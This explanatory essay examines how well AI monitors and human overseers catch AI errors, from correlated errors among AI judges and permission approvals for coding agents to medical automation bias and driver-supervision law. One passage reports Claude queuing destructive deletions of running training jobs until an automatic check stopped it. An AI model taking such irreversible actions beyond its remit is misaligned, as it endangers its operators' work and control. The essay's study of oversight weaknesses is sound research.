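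Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models.

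Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. A large Qwen model judged that a smaller Qwen model had answered 71 percent of a set of questions correctly and a Llama model 67 percent. But on multiple-choice versions of questions from the same benchmark, the Llama model got 51 percent correct and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

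Adding more judges helps much less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

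effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Nine models are therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct 91 percent of the time.

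The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli estimated that differences in how much people disagreed explained only a small part of the shortfall. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of AI judge, but its data could not separate shared training from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters.

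Choosing a monitor from another company does not reliably solve the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This is the joint-miss formula in another form. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent, 2.9 percent of false claims get past both at the higher correlation and 2.2 percent at the lower. Halving the second model's rate to 2.5 percent while keeping the higher correlation brings the joint figure down to 1.9 percent, so in this example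 a more accurate monitor helps more than one from a different family.

The measured difference between same-family and different-family pairs of models was also small. Both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in different-family pairs. With another type of probe, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. Reading internal activity instead of text reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 percent because the probes were more accurate, though their errors were no less correlated.

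An overseer who does not know the right answer can catch some shared errors by looking for contradictions. A model that accepts both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" must be wrong about one of them. But a model that accepts the first and rejects the second is consistent and wrong about both. Gorbett and colleagues found that models trained to be consistent mostly make errors of this second kind, so a low rate of contradictions is weak evidence that two monitors are right.

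One clear advantage of AI monitors is that they check material people usually don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the papers' code and found problems in it, and one said a human reviewer would not have done so.

### Tests and outside measurements

A test checks what a piece of work does, regardless of what its author believes it does. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), four AI models reviewed a program that handles medical diagnosis codes. A code for an external cause, such as a fall, may never be the main diagnosis, but the program allowed it. All four models missed this error in all five attempts. A test based on the written coding rules would catch it immediately, even if nobody reviewing the program knew the rule. However, the comparison favors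 tests because the person who planted the errors knew what to test for. Two of the four models also came from the same company.

Tests catch only the errors they check for. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, studied changes that AI agents proposed to Django, a widely used program for building websites. They found that stronger tests reject about 19 percent of the changes that pass the standard tests of a popular benchmark. They gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes that had passed the standard tests, 55 of them wrong and 35 correct. The reviewers could read all the code and run their own tests, but did not see the messages of the agent that wrote the change.

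The best AI reviewer in the study accepted 67 percent of the wrong changes at the lowest effort setting and still accepted 45 percent at the highest. So even a monitor that can examine the work directly misses many errors. The true rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger tests checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a tool with this kind of AI reviewer.

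An agent that has not thought of accented names will probably not test for them, so its own tests can all pass while 412 customers are missing. An overseer learns more from a test written by someone else, or from a measurement of the result. The number of customers the agent tried to copy doesn't show how many arrived, just as the valve light at Three Mile Island didn't show whether the valve had closed. Results are easy to measure in a database, but elsewhere measuring them can be slow or impossible. If an AI recommends a treatment, whether the patient recovers is an independent check on the recommendation, but the overseer may find out too late to help that patient.

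### A proof that nobody has to read

Mathematics allows a much stronger check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without a break. The day after its release, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result with computer checks, described in his *Alpöge/Claude proof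 of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The check fails if any step of the proof does not follow, so people do not have to rely on Claude's account of the proof or judge whether its reasoning was honest or whether it noticed every difficulty. They do have to trust the relatively small program that does the checking, and they can run the check separately on different computers. They also have to make sure the proof does not assume anything it should not, such as its own conclusion.

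The computer cannot check whether the statement it has verified is the one people meant. According to the Riemann hypothesis, for example, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one particular line, apart from a known series of exceptions. Someone who defined the function slightly wrong, or listed too many exceptions, could get a flawless proof of something else. Lean also has conventions that may surprise a newcomer, such as treating a number divided by zero as zero. Mathematicians therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, which are far shorter than the proof.

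Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a written specification, but for most everyday work, the hard part is writing down exactly what people want. Someone could correctly prove that the copying program transfers every record whose name uses only the 26 letters of the English alphabet, and the 412 customers would still be missing.

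## How well people catch the errors of AI systems

Most work that people give to AI does not come with a proof that a computer can check, so a person has to judge whether it is right. Researchers can measure how well people do this by showing them AI output that the researchers already know is wrong.

### Wrong advice in medicine

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, and the researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct one about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the most experienced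 just over 45 percent.

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. A wrong answer did not necessarily mean a missed cancer, since a reader could be wrong by choosing a neighbouring point on the scale. Readers were also choosing between their own answer and one already on the screen, over a single short series of images. The results do not show how the same people would do after a year with software that was nearly always right.

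### The colonoscopy study

A doctor who regularly uses AI might also become worse at finding what the AI misses. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and ran it on randomly chosen days.

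The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

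Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study's design does not rule out several others. The days with and without AI were random, but the main comparison is between two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also differed somewhat between the periods. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between patients from a waiting list and earlier ones.

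In the second period, doctors who had the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, more than without it but less than the 28.4 percent the same clinics had found before they owned it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI had lowered the doctors' unaided performance, which would also make AI look more helpful than it is in trials that compare doctors with and without it. But both rates could also have been below 28.4 percent because patients in the second period had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more rushed. Advanced adenomas matter more for the patient, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

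A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
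| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group did measurably better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent Polish estimate was 0.69, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in the Norwegian clinics, although a smaller one is possible.

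The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the software is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had stopped fully using their skill rather than lost it, perhaps because they had got used to help. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones. Some of its less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, whose before-and-after comparison at four clinics is weak evidence for the general claim that AI makes doctors worse.

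### People and AI together

Whether a doctor adds anything to an AI system depends on how the two perform together. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things human oversight might achieve. The person may take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or, most ambitiously, work with it so well that the pair does better than either would alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people made decisions. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent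 of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

A little arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases, the person corrects a share c of its errors, and the person wrongly overturns a share f of its correct answers. Then

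accuracy together = a + (1 − a)c − af

Suppose a reviewer corrects 45 percent of an AI's errors and overturns 5 percent of its correct answers. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer fixes 4.5 answers in every 100 and spoils 4.5, so accuracy doesn't change. If the AI improves to 99 percent, the same reviewer fixes about half an answer in every 100 and spoils almost 5, so accuracy falls to 94.5 percent. The reviewer performs as well as before, but there are now 99 correct answers for every error instead of 9.

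The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used AI from 2023 or earlier, so their averages are weak evidence about current models. The arithmetic still applies, and becomes less favorable to reviewers as models improve, but it assumes that a wrong objection is as bad as a missed error. If a reviewer can only pause a payment and ask a question, a wrong objection wastes a few minutes and a right one may save a large sum, so even a reviewer who objects too often can be worth having. These experiments, like the one with the radiologists, also mostly had people answer a series of questions with the AI's answer in front of them, which is a different task from finding the one wrong step in a long day's work.

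### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent were bad, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users are also willing to refuse, since they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. But anyone can tell whether a plan is what they asked for, whereas judging a command takes technical knowledge, and the user may have approved dozens like it that day.

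Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out what people miss. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one of the permission requests, and 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. That looks like the decline Mackworth measured with his clock, but some of it could be because people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

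Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic check, an AI classifier that blocks actions it judges to be harmful. The published totals show how the two sets of errors overlap:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row shows how often people caught the dangers that an automated system missed, which is rarely measured directly. The testers refused 6 of those 116 commands, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked. If the testers and the check had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, although the exact rate is uncertain with only six refusals.

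The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and a mistake would not have harmed them. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automatic check, so it had an interest in how the comparison turned out. However, many real users do not review commands at all. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

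Experience changes how people supervise these agents. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent, Blockchain News reports. But the experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, much as a driver does with partial automation. Some of the increase may occur because a person who no longer gets requests has to interrupt to object. Users may also interrupt because they changed their minds, not because they caught an error, so these figures don't measure how well people catch errors.

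### Forty-five times as much code

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. In it, the company reported that Claude had written more than 90 percent of its code contributions in September, and that the average engineer had contributed more than 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024. Engineers increasingly "direct and review" the work instead of writing it line by line. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic does not define a contribution in the prospectus or say how much of the code goes into use without human changes.

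Suppose that in 2024 a colleague needed 20 minutes (an invented figure) to review what one engineer wrote in a day. At the same pace, 45 times as much code would take 15 hours, so an engineer who did nothing else for eight hours would get through about half of it. People at Anthropic therefore cannot be reading all of the code as closely as they could in 2024. They must be reading faster, reading only part of it, or leaving some of the checking to machines. The prospectus lists reviewing code among Claude's jobs.

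More code does not necessarily mean more mistakes per line or worse reviews. Much of the extra code may be routine, and an engineer who reads only the riskiest tenth of it may catch more of the serious errors than one who used to skim everything. Lines of code are also a poor measure of productivity. Earlier in the year, when output per engineer was eight times the 2024 level, the median researcher in an internal poll estimated only about four times as much useful output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But even if AI-written code had a tenth as many errors per line, 45 times as much code would contain four and a half times as many errors. Judging the reviews would require knowing how many of those errors reach users, or how many planted errors the reviewers find.

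People with too much to check do not necessarily divide their attention well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline cases. These were small workshops that recorded people's experiences, so their results do not show which approach catches the most errors.

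Programmers use shortcuts too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Shen and colleagues found that faulty code can pass the standard tests, which makes the second assumption risky.

### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

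Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". This is Bainbridge's argument applied to AI. People who leave the work to an agent lose the alertness and knowledge they need to supervise it. Constant requests for approval also encourage quick, habitual answers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers may use these approvals to train the next model. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careless approval even easier.

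The argument combines a loss of attention within a session with a lasting loss of ability, and the evidence for the two is very different. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, which supports a loss of attention, but a person who is worn out after 50 requests may be fine the next morning. The best medical evidence for a lasting loss of ability is the Polish study, but the Norwegian trial found no loss after the AI was gone. Mitchell and colleagues also cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But those people were using AI to write, not overseeing it, and a difference in brain activity during a task does not show that an ability has disappeared.

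The data from coding agents don't show a simple decline either. Experienced users hand over more of the approvals but interrupt more often. This gives some support to an objection that Mitchell and colleagues consider, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and people have to keep up with its plan as it unfolds, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The reply is reasonable, but it explains why adaptation might be slow, not why people would get steadily worse.

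Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that they wouldn't solve the problem, because reading an explanation takes the same attention as checking the work, and a fluent explanation may just make people more trusting. The results with approval requests partly support this, since the dangerous command was on the screen for the testers to read. Mitchell and colleagues offer no measurements of training on approvals. Lang and colleagues' proof about raters who see only part of an AI's work makes the worry about such training plausible, but the raters in the proof were not getting worse over time.

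The best remedy depends on whether people's performance declines through fatigue or loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice without AI, among other measures. Breaks and rotation are cheap and should help if the problem is mainly fatigue. Regular work without AI costs far more when the AI does most of a company's work, and is worthwhile only if people lose skills they need to catch its errors. On present evidence, the case for breaks is stronger than the case for regular work without AI.

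### How checking AI differs from driving

The drivers in the crashes described earlier had a few seconds to act. Many people who check AI have far longer and can review what they have seen.

| | Supervising a car | Checking an AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Seconds | Often hours or days |
| Second look | Not possible | Possible if there is a record |
| Recognising the fault | Most drivers can | May take an expert |
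| Amount to check | One road at a time | Can grow much faster than the staff |
| Learning of a miss | Usually at once | Sometimes after years, or never |

The extra time helps prevent errors only if the AI waits for review before acting. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs across about two thousand groups of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The automatic check stopped it. An overseer reading the log the next day would have had time to understand the mistake but couldn't have prevented it. A person or an automated system has to check irreversible actions beforehand, and then the supervisor is back to answering requests one after another.

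When work isn't urgent, an overseer can check a sample of it, but a driver can't supervise a car this way. Suppose an AI has processed 10,000 insurance claims and got 1 percent of them wrong. A person who checks 300 at random and recognises every error has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one. If the person recognises only half of the errors, the chance drops to about 78 percent. That is still a good chance of discovering a problem with the system, which the company can then correct before processing the claims again. But if only one of the 10,000 claims contains a disastrous error, the sample has a 3 percent chance of including it. Sampling works well for measuring common errors but hardly ever catches rare ones, which drivers also miss.

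Knowledge matters more in these tasks than quick reactions, because more time does not help people who cannot tell that something is wrong. Any licensed driver who sees a fire truck in the lane knows it is a danger, but a person who does not know what a command does may not recognize that it is dangerous. The radiologists could take as long as they wanted to question a rating, and the more experienced ones did better.

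The other large difference is how soon people learn of their mistakes. A driver who fails to brake finds out immediately. A doctor who misses an adenoma may hear of it years later, if the patient develops cancer, and a programmer who misses a bug may have changed jobs by the time someone finds it. Until then, their approvals seem correct. To make up for this delay, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer finds them. This is easier and much safer than faking a failure in a moving car, because a programmer can put a faulty line into a proposed change, tell the reviewer afterwards whether they caught it, and remove it before anyone uses the code.

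## Laws that make a person responsible for watching

Few laws that require a human supervisor also require anyone to measure how much that supervisor catches, whether by planting errors or by another method. After making a person responsible, lawmakers regulate the machine. In driving, national traffic law imposes the duty by treating someone who uses partial automation as the driver. The rules for the car itself come from a forum run by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Europe, Japan and many other countries. The United States is outside that system, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles. US regulators and courts mostly step in after something has gone wrong.

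### Permanent monitoring under Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 covers partial automation. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions* (2024), the text sent to governments for a vote, requires drivers to "permanently monitor the environment and vehicle/system performance" and stay responsible throughout. The introduction acknowledges that drivers are likely to supervise less as the system gets better, and that cars may be unable to follow every country's traffic rules. It says the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for" the second problem, without requiring anyone to show that it does.

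The car must track the driver's hands and gaze, warn a driver who disengages, and stop if the driver ignores the warnings. Looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road. But UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring cannot directly detect "cognitive disengagement", so a driver who stares at an obstacle and waits for the car to brake, as some did on Volvo's test track, would pass. A look at the road need last only 0.2 seconds to count as renewed attention, the same figure as in Ford's BlueCruise. Unlike Ford's system, a car approved under this rule must respond to a series of short glances away by a method the manufacturer chooses, such as requiring a longer look at the road.

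Governments are now considering whether to require less contact with the wheel. An April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars stop asking drivers to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. A UN working party has also adopted a draft of a larger revision and sent it on for a vote. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the revision's better driver monitoring but worried that more hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car would bring assistance too close to full automation. The finding that holding the wheel helps drivers when the car drifts without warning somewhat supports that worry.

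### Ten seconds to take over

The driver has much less to do in a Level 3 car. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system drives the car and must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. If it cannot handle a situation, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It keeps driving meanwhile and makes the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system stops the car, but it may not start doing so until at least 10 seconds after the request, unless there is a severe failure.

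Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments, though some people took longer. A driver who responds too slowly need not crash, because the car stops by itself. The car must detect signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movements, but these can be up to 30 seconds old. If it finds none, it can warn the driver for 15 seconds before it issues a transition demand, and must then wait another 10 seconds before it starts to stop. A driver who fell asleep just after a check could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or almost 2 kilometres at top speed, before the car began to stop.

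For an unplanned event, the system must issue the demand "upon detection", so it issues no demand if it misses the event. The regulation also requires the system to recognise every situation in which it has to hand back control, but this requirement cannot guarantee that it will. The driver may legally be watching a film when the system misses one.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. They include a new UN regulation, number 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, a documented argument that the car is safe. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs,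 argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. It also wants a clear definition of the "fallback user", the person who may have to take over. In its safety case, a manufacturer could include good evidence about how fallback users perform, or simply assert that they will respond.

### How a Florida jury divided the fault

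On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but did not brake or warn the driver, McGee. He had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at the car's speed. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

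McGee testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road, but that he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Nearly all the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track had also expected the car to act.

Autopilot had locked the driver out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on that drive. He could end a lockout by putting the car in park and then back into drive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The judge ruled before the trial that a jury could find the design defective because it did too little to keep drivers attentive and because it let them use Autopilot on roads it was not built for.

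Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been looking for his phone even without Autopilot. But in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It put Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Tesla owed the two plaintiffs a total of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with them.

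The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes a company for offering one safety feature without adding others that were not standard in 2019, such as a camera to monitor the driver. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award makes no sense when the jury mostly blamed the driver. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber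 of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

The Chamber has a point about hindsight, and a driver with his foot on the accelerator is an imperfect test of supervision. But the lockouts are harder to dismiss, because Tesla's system had recorded 23 times that the driver was not supervising and each time let him resume within moments.

The percentages of fault have to add up to 100, so they do not measure how much each side could have done to prevent the crash. McGee could have prevented it by looking up, and if the plaintiffs' expert was right, Tesla could have prevented it with a longer lockout.

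### What the EU requires for AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes AI used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on welfare benefits. Gaube and colleagues explain that the overseer's role is to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place. An ordinary coding agent does not normally fall into this category, even if it could do serious damage to a company's records.

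The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, either by building in tools or by telling the deployer what to put in place. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk.

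Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do. The evidence suggests that some of it is much harder than the wording implies:

| What overseers must be able to do | What happened when people tried something similar |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Testers refused 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands from a coding agent |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | Warning people that they tend to miss rare hazards did not measurably help them |
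| Interpret the output correctly | The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 20 percent of the time when the AI's was wrong |
| Override the output or decide not to use it | On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone |
| Stop the system | The operator in Tempe could brake at any time but looked up a second before the crash |

These results come from particular tasks, and a well-trained overseer with enough time might do better. But awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. A provider could meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in a manual, even if overseers kept approving whatever they saw.

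For AI that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, since both look at the same pair of similar faces.

The high-risk rules were due to apply to most such systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. So there is no record yet of how regulators judge whether oversight is "effective".

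### The case against requiring a human

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should not use at all, while agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the algorithms' faults.

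In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, this protects the system and the company behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits her description fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The operator had been distracted, so she was hardly an innocent scapegoat, but no one was convicted for Uber's decisions, such as removing the second operator. The Florida jury did give the manufacturer part of the blame, but in a civil suit for damages.

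### What a named person can still do

Defenders of human oversight reply that somebody has to answer for a decision. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that human control gives a clear basis for allocating responsibility, because a person can show that they did what was reasonable at the critical stage. This would protect careful operators as well as expose careless ones, but it depends on what the law counts as reasonable. If the standard is constant attention for hours, nearly everyone will fall short at some point, and Elish's objection still applies. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn against giving overseers "the responsibility, but not the agency" to prevent harm.

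An overseer can also be useful without catching many individual errors. A caseworker who notices five strange refusals in a week can have the system switched off before it makes a thousand more. She needs the authority to do this and an employer who will not punish her for a false alarm.

People affected by a decision also benefit from being able to talk to someone. EU data protection law gives them a right to human intervention in many decisions made entirely by machine. An applicant can explain, for example, that the income on file belongs to someone else with the same name. A reviewer who read only the file would miss that error, just as the algorithm did.

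Even a reviewer who catches one error in twenty helps the people in those cases. Whether this answers Green depends on what would have happened without the reviewer. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials working without an algorithm wrongly refuse 400 benefit claims a year. An algorithm would wrongly refuse 1,000, and a reviewer would reverse 50 of those. Compared with the algorithm alone, the reviewer spares 50 people. But if the agency could adopt the algorithm only by promising human review, the promise led to 950 wrong refusals instead of 400. Defenders of oversight usually make the first comparison and Green the second, so both can be right.

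### Rules that would test the supervisor

Green proposes that agencies should have to produce evidence that a planned form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. A similar rule for cars could build on Volvo's experiments, in which 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle. Ordinary drivers would supervise the car for a long, uneventful stretch on a test track and then meet an obstacle that the car does not detect. If 300 drivers took part and all avoided the obstacle, a regulator could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such drivers would hit it.

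For AI, the provider or deployer would plant known errors in the output and count how many the overseers catch. The overseers would need the same training, workload and time per case as the people who will do the real job. The errors should include ones that the system has made and failed to notice, since easy errors would make the overseers seem more effective than they are. The provider or deployer would also have to count the correct outputs that overseers reverse. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the test should compare results with and without the overseer.

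A rule of this kind needs a pass mark and consequences for falling short of it. If too many people miss the danger, the company could lower the car's top speed, restrict where the system works, add an independent sensor, or show that the system is safe enough with nobody watching. The company would have to repeat the test after any update that changes which failures remain. The NTSB's recommendations on driver monitoring would improve attention, but they would not by themselves show whether attentive drivers step in.

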